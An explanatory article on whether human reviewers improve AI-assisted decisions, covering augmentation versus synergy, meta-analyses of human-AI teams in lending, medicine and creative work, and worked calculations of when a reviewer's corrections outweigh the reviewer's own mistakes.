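# Do humans in the loop improve AI decisions? Human review of outputs and human bias at the input

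## What does a human in the loop do, and how is the effect measured?

A human in the loop is a person who supplies, checks or decides something in each case that an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles. Banks, hospitals, courts and recruiters use this arrangement, as does anyone who reads over a chatbot's draft before sending it. The usual argument for it is that people and machines are good at different things, and the psychologist Paul Fitts listed such differences in 1951. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, gives a modern version in which machines bring speed and accuracy while people bring context, judgment and accountability, but it questions whether these strengths combine so neatly. Testing whether they do requires defining what the person does, what to compare the result with, and what counts as a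 better result.

### Where people act on a loan application

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at a Chinese company that lends to small-business owners. Since mid-2023 an AI model there has assessed every application and a loan officer has made the final decision.

People shape the result well before that officer opens the file. They choose what a credit model should predict, and there are many options. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners with text dating from 2007, describes several. The FICO score, the best-known American credit score, ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Other models rank customers by the revenue they should bring in their first year, or by the chance that they will close the account.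 A customer who always clears the balance on time ranks high in a model that predicts delinquency but may rank low in one that predicts revenue. Managers also set the cut-off score above which the bank will lend.

People also choose the labels, the recorded answers from which a model learns. For a loan, the natural label is whether the borrower repaid, though somebody still has to decide how late a payment must be before the account counts as bad. A lender could instead use its officers' past decisions, but the model would then predict what an officer would have decided, including any mistakes, rather than whether the borrower will repay.

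Then someone enters the facts. At the Chinese lender, a customer officer helps the applicant with the form and collects personal details and the business's accounts, while the system gathers more than 20,000 further variables from credit registries, data vendors and other sources. Mistakes at this step directly affect the score. For example, according to the FDIC manual, some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and a scoring model may then use the highest balance ever drawn instead. This makes the customer look closer to the limit than he is and lowers his score. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* relays a related concern, that a consumer may get no chance to correct an inaccurate credit report before the lender acts on it. Some errors are deliberate. The slides for *Rise of the Machines*, a study of car loans, cite 2013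 work by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate the figures so that applications go through. With a chatbot, the equivalent step is when the user words the request.

The Chinese lender's model returns a report with a recommendation to approve or deny, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The loan officer is the reviewer, who can accept, change or reject this output. He usually spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer before deciding. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. The Open Risk Manual, a reference work on risk management, separates high-side overrides, which refuse an application that the system would accept, from low-side overrides, which accept one that the system would refuse. Low-side overrides were routine at this company, where 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024 carried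 a recommendation to deny. The company had brought people back mainly to approve more applicants, rather than to catch the model's mistakes, because a cap on interest rates had led its fully automatic process to reject so many that the business could not grow.

This officer decides every case, but other arrangements involve people less directly. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, use "on the loop" for someone who monitors a system and steps in only as needed, and "out of the loop" when people have no part in running it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, suggest fraud detection as a job for a person on the loop, and add "human in command" for people who hold final authority over what the system is for. These differences affect how to interpret a result. A monitor who opens five files in a hundred can correct at most five of those decisions,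 so a small average effect does not necessarily mean that she intervened badly.

The term "human in the loop" often blurs these distinctions, as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing*. They advise asking whether the person acts while the system is learning or while it is making decisions, and distinguish receiving information from having control.

### Three measurements

In an invented example, a bank takes 100 old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. Loan officers working alone judge 70 correctly, the model alone judges 80 correctly, and officers who see the model's recommendation judge 76 correctly. The officers made six more correct decisions with the model than without it, but four fewer than the model made alone. By this measure, the bank would have done better to leave the officers out.

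Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define the two comparisons formally. Write H, AI and HAI for the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the combination:

- Augmentation: HAI > H
- Synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

The invented bank has augmentation but not synergy, because people using the model scored 76, compared with 70 for people alone and 80 for the model alone. If the bank had not tested the model alone, it would have recorded the result as a success. Most research omits that test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured differences between people with generative AI and people without it, and only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

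Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that varied the task while keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People did better with the AI than without it in both tasks, which is called augmentation, but the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone only in the bird task, which is called synergy.

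Which comparison matters depends on what would happen if the human and the AI didn't work together. If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the alternative is a person without the AI, so it makes sense to measure augmentation. A lender that is free to automate needs to know whether there is synergy.

A study also cannot measure the effect of human review if it only compares an algorithm alone with humans alone. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates under algorithmic underwriting than under the human process. A lender cannot tell from those figures whether having an officer review the algorithm's decisions would have helped. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, isolated the effect of being able to override the algorithm. They took lenders who already relied on a machine-generated credit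 score and gave a random half of them a slider to adjust it.

The three measurements also have to come from comparable cases. The Chinese lender used people only from 2016 to 2020, AI only from 2021 to mid-2023, and both since then. A gap between these phases could be due to differences between the years, the new officers hired for the combined phase, or the cap on interest rates, which had changed which loans made sense. Instead of comparing phases, Chen and colleagues compare the profit from the officer's decision on each loan with an estimate of the profit from the AI's recommendation.

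### Putting different studies on one scale

Researchers cannot directly average results measured in different units, such as six more correct decisions, eight minutes saved and half a point on a seven-point scale. To pool studies, they convert each result into Hedges' g by subtracting one group's average from the other's and dividing by the pooled standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. If the bank's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the six-point gain over the officers alone is a g of about 0.6, and the four-point loss against the model is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Analysts flip the sign for measures where lower numbers are better, such as time or errors.

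The uncorrected ratio tends to be too large in small samples, and Hedges' version corrects for that. With 20 officers in each group, the correction reduces the ratio by about 2%.

A g does not measure practical value. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same six-point gain would give a g of 1.2, but the bank would be no better off. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution in *AutoAnalysis* that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common scale does not make them worth the same to the person who has to choose.

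### Systematic and random error

Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 10%, and four officers estimate it at 6, 13, 9 and 12%. Their estimates contain random error, or noise, which scatters in both directions and leaves the average at exactly 10%. Now suppose the applicant runs a restaurant, and four other officers who all distrust restaurants estimate 15, 14, 16 and 15%. Their average is 15% because they share a systematic error, or bias, and asking more officers with the same prejudice would not bring it closer to 10%.

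If b is the shared lean, σ the standard deviation of the scatter and n the number of independent estimates, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

Only the term containing n shrinks as the number of estimates grows. The missing credit limits are a source of bias, like the restaurant example, because they can only lower scores for one bank's customers. A clerk's typos in the income field are closer to noise. Noise still matters to an applicant, who gets one decision rather than the average of many.

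### What counts as quality

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and lenders do not. Say that a bad loan costs the bank $10,000 and that turning away a good customer costs $1,000 in lost profit. The mistakes in the invented example might divide like this:

| | Correct | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70 | 8 | 22 | $102,000 |
| Model alone | 80 | 10 | 10 | $110,000 |
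| Officers with model | 76 | 4 | 20 | $60,000 |

The combination fell short on accuracy, but it performs best of the three when errors are weighted by their seriousness, so it has synergy by that measure. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Some studies also measure fairness between groups, which can change independently of accuracy. Kaya and Bogers compared how often recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, selected qualified women and qualified men. If recruiters contact 30% of the qualified women and 40% of the qualified men, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US guidelines use as a rough minimum. Kaya and Bogers treat this threshold as a rule of thumb that may not suit Europe. A field experiment by Tian Lu, described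 in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), measured both the accuracy and the fairness of loan officers' decisions.

Written work has to be rated. In a 2022 study by Lai and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues include in their 2024 review, summaries written by people alone scored 5.8 out of 7, summaries written by the AI alone scored 4.7, and AI summaries edited by people scored 5.5. With this much variety, results are hard to compare. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the tasks and measures in more than 100 papers, called for common frameworks.

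### Who knows the right answer?

A bank can eventually check whether a lending decision was right, but only if it made the loan, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects Chen and colleagues' profit figures, which cover only approved loans and so miss any good customer whom an officer turned away.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial way round this problem while studying judges who set bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. In lending terms, officers see the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases. The number of wrong refusals in each half is the number of applicants who would have repaid minus the number who were approved and did repay. The first of these numbers is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same share of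 each half on average, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it. This gives the difference in error rates between officers with and without AI, though not either rate itself. The method assumes that the recommendation affects the applicant only through the officer's decision. Because the AI never decides a case alone in such an experiment, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the difference between its error rate and the officers'.

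Often there is no known outcome to check a decision against. Jobindex does not learn whether the candidates it contacts get the job. It only has their replies, and 71% of them never reply. For summaries and many diagnoses, the reference answer is another person's judgment. Researchers commonly ask several people and check that they agree. This helps catch random errors, which show up as disagreement, but does little against a bias the raters share. If the AI has the same bias, its biased answers are scored as correct and a reviewer's corrections are scored as wrong.

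*AutoAnalysis* has this problem in its own method. AI agents screened the studies, and a checking agent from a different model family agreed with 90% of their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that this agreement does not establish accuracy against an independent standard, because different models may make similar errors.

### The two claims

Many people believe that a human in the loop reliably raises quality. Wilson and colleagues find this belief so common online that it dominates AI-generated search summaries on the subject. For the gain to be reliable, it should hold across tasks and measures. Showing that a human and an AI together outperform either one alone requires scores for the human, the AI, and the combination.

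The other claim is that input bias does more damage than output error. Input bias is systematic error that people introduce before the AI answers, through the choice of what to predict, the labels, the facts or the request. Output error is a wrong answer or decision, whether made by the AI or the reviewer. The argument is that an officer's mistake harms one applicant, while biased labels can affect every application the model scores. But a single mistake can be serious, a bias can be slight, and a reviewer may catch either. Reviewers can also be as consistently biased as labels, so a test that compared input bias with only random output errors would determine the result in advance.

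## Does adding a human beat the better of the two alone?

On average, it does not. The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and, from 5,126 papers, kept the 74 that gave scores for people alone, the AI alone and the combination. Those papers contain 106 experiments but provide 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several forms of AI advice or scored the work in more than one way.

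On average, humans and AI together did better than people working alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 and a 95% confidence interval (a range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.53 to 0.74. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 and an interval of −0.39 to −0.07. These experiments therefore show augmentation without synergy, as in the example of the invented bank.

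The shortfall is the more robust of the two results. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any single effect size, experiment or paper. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, as would happen if some small studies with disappointing results were never published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for the shortfall.

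### Who was better to begin with

Sometimes the person is the better of the two and sometimes the AI is, and the result depends heavily on which. These are the averages that Vaccaro and colleagues report for the combination against each possible baseline, with positive numbers favouring the combination:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against human alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
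|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

Some numbers that ought to match, such as 0.40 and 0.46, differ slightly because each column comes from its own statistical model.

Where the AI was better alone, people did much better with its help, but the combination fell well short of the AI alone. Where people were better alone, the combination outperformed both. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. The experiment on hotel reviews and birds fits this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because the tasks on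 which people beat the AI differ from the others in many ways besides people's skill.

Human involvement looks better when the combination is compared with the AI alone. Over all 370 effect sizes, the combination was ahead by 0.30, though the interval, from −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. That lead comes from the tasks on which the AI did badly. The average could still matter to an organisation that has to choose between full automation and human review before it knows how good its AI is. To pick the better of the human and the AI, an organisation has to test them, and most have not.

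The comparison is also slightly biased against human-AI teams, because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores. Chance may have raised that score, so it tends to slightly overstate the better performer's true ability. This matters mostly when the person and the AI perform about equally well, and it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as −0.54.

### How much the experiments disagree

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one use of AI, because the results varied so much between experiments. The usual measure of this variation is I², the share of the differences among effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. For synergy, I² was 97.7%. It would be near zero if every experiment had measured the same underlying effect and the results had differed only because of chance differences in who took part.

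I² measures the share of variation that is real, but not how large the real differences are. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, and about four in ten are above zero. Similarly, 140 of 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy favoured the combination over the better of the two alone.

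Some of the variation in results is related to the type of AI system and task. The average effect was −0.59 for simpler statistical models and −0.02 for deep learning, the layered neural networks behind most current AI. Yes-or-no decisions averaged −0.53 and numerical estimates −0.81, while choices among several categories averaged 0.11, with an interval that includes zero. Several other factors made no significant difference, including whether the AI explained its answer, whether it displayed its confidence and whether the participants were experts.

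Vaccaro and colleagues list further limits. They could only include tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, which rules out work that neither could do without the other. Their participants ranged from doctors to students to people doing small online jobs for pay. Researchers chose the tasks and set-ups, which may not resemble how organisations use AI. For 65 of the effect sizes, researchers simulated the AI's answers rather than using a working AI.

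Another limit is that findings about earlier AI may not carry over to newer AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in *AutoAnalysis*. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy by year of publication rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have expected clear synergy by now.

### Generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* provides a check on the 2024 review because it shares almost no studies with it and covers only experiments with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In its October 2026 run, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated augmentation at 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy at −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). After they removed eight experiments with unusually extreme results, synergy was −0.20, still clearly below zero.

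The two intervals for synergy overlap, so the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 is not evidence that adding a human now hurts performance more. But the upward trend in the earlier data did not continue with generative AI. One possible reason is that a better AI outperforms people on more tasks, and in the 2024 data the combination did worse than the AI alone on such tasks. The newer data partly fit this explanation. People gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were, and the AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks.

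The newer figure for synergy comes from only 54 of the collection's 451 experiments, the ones that also tested the AI alone. Those 54 may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because review takes time, many of the models tested are older than those now on sale. AI agents did the work on the collection, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked it by hand for 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study.

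### Writing, ideas and code

The most hopeful 2024 results were for creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. Synergy was 0.19 for creation tasks and −0.27 for decision tasks, a statistically significant difference. However, the interval for creation tasks, based on 34 effect sizes, runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Because it includes zero, it does not establish synergy.

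Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight, such as the idea for a picture, with routine parts that an AI can fill in, such as the picture's ordinary details. Another possible explanation is that people achieved more synergy on creation tasks because they were the stronger partner. In the table, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks, against 0.22 on decision tasks, which suggests that the AI systems in the creation experiments were weak. If so, the advantage would shrink as the systems improved. The 2024 analysis tested the type of task and the relative skill of the two sides separately, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

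By the time of *AutoAnalysis*, people and generative AI performed about equally on creation tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found a similar result. The difference in creativity between AI alone and people alone was −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16. About half of its results involved GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. The two projects are not fully independent, because *AutoAnalysis* used the review's studies as one of its starting points.

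People who worked with AI were more creative than people who worked without it, by 0.27 (interval 0.02 to 0.53), but leaving out any one of certain studies makes the interval include zero. The gain was largest for inventing products, at 0.74. For creative writing it was 0.05 (interval −0.41 to 0.51). People were clearly better than the AI alone at creative writing, so we would expect a gain there based on the 2024 pattern, but the interval is too wide to confirm one or rule it out. Laypeople gained 0.65 from the AI, while academics and business people had no measurable gain.

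Holzner and colleagues did not pool comparisons between the combination and the AI alone, so their pooled estimate of 0.27 does not measure synergy. They cite work on ChatGPT that found no significant gain in creativity from adding people to the model's output.

They also found that ideas from people who used AI resembled one another more than ideas from people who did not, which scoring each idea separately would miss. The effect on diversity was −0.86. This estimate is based on only six comparisons from four studies, but it stayed well below zero whichever one they removed. Less diversity may not matter to a writer who wants one good story, but a company that asks 200 employees for ideas could receive slightly better proposals with less variety, and would probably be worse off if it was looking for a single unusual idea.

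The evidence on programming is harder to isolate. *AutoAnalysis* drew on two reviews of AI coding assistants, but its overall averages combine coding with every other kind of task.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

A person who uses an AI system every day may learn where it fails, but most participants in these experiments had no chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis treated their participants. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning that participants weren't told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, and those supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

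Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for conditions with and without feedback. They used a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, including some that account for unpublished studies. Each 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the models' assumptions hold.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
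| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In the bottom row, explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss, and explanations with feedback with an apparent gain. Berger and colleagues describe the gain as positive synergy, but the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. They have stronger evidence that feedback made a difference than that it produced synergy. With explanations present, the estimated difference feedback made was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback mattered as under models in which it didn't. Without explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered.

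This could explain why an AI's explanations seem to add little to its plain answers, even though many designers expected them to help people catch its mistakes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people with an explained AI did better on classification tasks than people alone, with an effect size of 0.59. Adding the explanation to the AI's plain answer improved performance by only 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. If Berger and colleagues are right, an explanation helps mainly once a person has seen enough outcomes to know which explanations go with right answers. *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to larger gains over people alone, but that is augmentation, and it does not test this idea about feedback.

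All of this evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to a random half of its participants and withheld it from the rest, so the comparison is between different studies with different tasks. Those with feedback asked people to predict reoffending, classify beer reviews, screen baggage X-rays or pick the winners of basketball games, among other things. If people and AI made different mistakes on those tasks, synergy would have been higher there even without feedback. Berger and colleagues tried to account for this by adding the characteristics recorded in the 2024 meta-analysis to their model, one at a time, and the direction of the result held in all 12 versions. This makes it somewhat less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result, but it does not rule out several acting together or something that nobody recorded.

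Three of the studies also had results for each successive case, which allowed a more direct look at learning. Over time, participants moved towards the AI when it was better than they were, but only if the task gave them informative signals about this. An average over a whole session mixes early cases with later ones, so it may understate what an experienced reviewer can do.

Feedback of this kind is easy to arrange in a laboratory but difficult in many workplaces. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback but poorly when it is noisy or late. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. A radiologist whose cases all go on to biopsy gets better feedback.

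*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) raises a more basic objection, which Berger and colleagues apply to some of the studies in the meta-analysis. Suppose a participant has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and sees his age, his record and the AI's prediction. If the researchers never tell her how often such defendants reoffend or how often the AI is right, even a perfect reasoner could not work out when to follow the AI. Hullman and colleagues argue that such experiments cannot show that people are biased in how they use AI advice, because they don't give participants the information they need to identify the right answer.

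The objection is strongest against explanations that blame the shortfall on human reasoning. The combination still scored lower than the better of the human and the AI alone, whatever the reason. How far this result applies in practice depends on what real reviewers know. Many of them also lack reliable figures on the AI's accuracy, so the experiments may describe their situation quite well. The experiments are probably too pessimistic about reviewers with good information and long experience.

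### Clinicians

Medicine is a useful test of that possibility because clinicians have years of training in the task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, much as laypeople gained more than professionals on creative tasks. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

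*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025, found that most reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI. The choice of comparison helps to explain why. A study can report a benefit when the combination beats clinicians alone, even if it does not beat the better of the two, which is augmentation without synergy. The review also found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

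There is still very little pooled clinical evidence on the large language models behind chatbots. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten eligible peer-reviewed studies from a search up to June 2025. Only two could be included in the pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy. In that estimate, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe drop in accuracy to an impossibly large improvement.

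On scores that combine diagnosis with treatment decisions, two studies gave an average gain of 4.88 percentage points, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12. The interval excludes zero, but it describes the average across settings like those already studied. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study in a new setting might fall. It ran from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41, so a hospital could not use the average to forecast its own result.

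The models also did not save time overall. Across three studies, clinicians using a model took an average of 0.4 minutes longer, with an interval that easily includes zero. Their clinical notes improved in quality, but between 26% and 36% contained factual errors, which Wang and colleagues consider enough to undermine the improvement. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not consistently outperform it.

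## When do a reviewer's corrections outweigh the reviewer's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct an AI's wrong answer or change a right answer to a wrong one. Whether review raises accuracy depends on what share of the wrong answers the reviewer corrects, what share of the right answers the reviewer makes wrong, and how often the AI is wrong.

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, c the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and s the probability that he spoils a right one. Then

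combined accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves the reviewer's net effect, (1 − a)c − as. This is positive only if

a < c / (c + s)

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. His break-even point is 0.40/0.45, or 88.9%. Over 10,000 cases he would have these effects:

| AI alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | AI with reviewer |
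|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1,080 | 365 | 80.2% |
| 88.9% | 444 | 444 | 88.9% |
| 95% | 200 | 475 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 40 | 495 | 94.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the AI is more accurate, he has fewer errors to find and more correct answers that he might wrongly change. With the 99% accurate AI, more than five times as many errors remain after his review as the AI makes alone.

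The break-even point depends only on the ratio of c to s. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

Passing this test is not enough for synergy. If the reviewer scored 85% without the AI, the 80.2% in the first row would be lower than that score.

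### When some mistakes cost more

If correcting a wrong answer saves K and spoiling a right one costs F, the condition becomes

a < cK / (cK + sF)

At the invented bank, a bad loan costs ten times as much as turning away a good customer. If the reviewer checks only the applications that the model approves, each correction stops a bad loan and each mistake turns away a good customer, so K is ten times F. This raises the break-even point from 88.9% to 98.8%, which means the reviewer is worth having unless almost all of the model's approvals are right.

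If he instead checks only refusals, a correction wins back a good customer, while a mistake approves a bad loan. With the same c and s, the break-even point falls to 44.4%, so he would lose the bank money unless more than 55.6% of the model's refusals were wrong.

A bank can also trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the model's cut-off score, which costs much less than paying reviewers. A fair test therefore compares reviewers with a model whose cut-off already reflects the cost of each kind of mistake.

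### One experiment, three tasks

The experiment on hotel reviews and birds also had a third task, classifying satellite images. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus warnings about the kinds of item the AI did badly on.

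Each participant labelled 30 items with help from a simulated AI, which the researchers set to be right on 22 of them, or 73%. Seven of its eight errors fell in two groups of five items that are easy to confuse or hard to judge, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, so participants had some reason to trust it too much.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combination |
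|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant difference from people alone |

The 69% and 90% figures that Vaccaro and colleagues cite appear to come from the participants who got the warnings. Without warnings, the AI's answers produced no significant overall gain in any of the three tasks. The bird result therefore supports telling reviewers where an AI fails more strongly than it supports simply adding a reviewer.

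Participants in the bird task scored 90%, or 27 items out of 30. The AI got five fewer right, so on average they corrected at least five of its eight errors, which puts c at about 0.63 or higher. In the hotel task, the combination scored about one item lower than the AI, so people spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected. These scores do not determine c and s separately, because many pairs of values give the same total.

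On one pair of woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, but people who also saw the warning did not. In the hotel task, the warnings helped because participants relied more on the AI for the other reviews, where it was right 95% of the time. Accuracy did not significantly improve on the reviews the warnings applied to. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong about a review still didn't know whether to override it. In one group of reviews, the AI was right only 20% of the time, so reversing its answer every time would have been right 80% of the time, but the results suggest that few people did this.

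The satellite task results don't fit well with Vaccaro and colleagues' idea that people who are better than an AI are also good at deciding when to trust it. People outperformed the AI by more than they did on the bird task, yet combining the two produced no detectable gain. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people already scored 90% on the satellite task, which left little room to improve, and that they caught the AI's errors without any warning. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a gain of a few points. But a skilled reviewer gains from an AI only if the AI is right on some of the cases the reviewer gets wrong.

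### Different mistakes

At the invented bank, the officers alone judge 70 of 100 applications correctly, and the model alone judges 80 correctly. Suppose the officers are wrong on all 20 applications that the model gets wrong, plus ten more. Even someone who always picked the better of the two answers would then get 80 right, the same as the model alone.

If the officers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they are also wrong on about 30% of the 20 applications the model gets wrong, which is six. Always picking the better answer would then give a score of 94, but the officers can't see which answer is better. They disagree with the model on 38 applications, and the model is right on 24 of those, so they have to choose correctly more than 24 times to outperform it. Their combined score in the example was 76, including 56 applications that both sides got right. If the officers never changed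 an answer that both sides agreed on, they chose correctly in 20 of the 38 disagreements, about as often as by tossing a coin.

When a reviewer and an AI make unrelated mistakes, the reviewer could correct some of the AI's, but needs some sign of which of them is right in a given case. The reviewer's confidence may help, as may the AI's confidence or a fact the AI lacks, such as a phone call in which the applicant explained a missed payment.

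*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much separate evidence can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, either one alone would flag 70 sick people and 999 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the two use independent evidence, both will flag 49 sick people and about ten healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. Together, they might justify a risky treatment that neither could justify alone.

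### Correlation neglect

That calculation fails if the doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, where the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, its agreement adds no information and the chance of illness stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the second flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%, a mistake called correlation neglect. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) quotes Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, comparing this to an echo chamber in which the AI repeats what a person already thinks and makes them more certain of it.

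Amin and colleagues work out the cost in a mathematical model. A person and an AI each see some of a common stock of clues about an unknown quantity, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, written τ, measures how informative a source is, and equals one divided by the variance of its error. If the person treats all of the AI's evidence as new, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

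1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H is the precision of the person's evidence, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence. The first term is the error the person would have if the two sets of evidence really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an expected error of 0.50 alone. Together, their expected error is 0.33 if they share no clues, 0.48 if the person already has 67% of the AI's clues, and 0.52 if he has 85%. At 85%, he would do better without the AI, even though it gives him new clues. If he allowed correctly for the overlap, his expected error would be 0.48.

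In this model, any AI, however weak, helps the person if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the AI makes the person worse unless it is strong enough. With 67% overlap and the same precisions for the person and prior knowledge, the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI is between about 0.68 and 1.10 times as informative as the person. Above 75% overlap, the combination never beats both.

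Some of what the model counts as human error may be missing information. When people do worse after seeing the AI's answer, the model attributes the loss to how they used the answer, because a perfect reasoner would never do worse for seeing it. But perfect use requires knowing how the AI's mistakes relate to one's own, and Amin and colleagues accept that people rarely know this.

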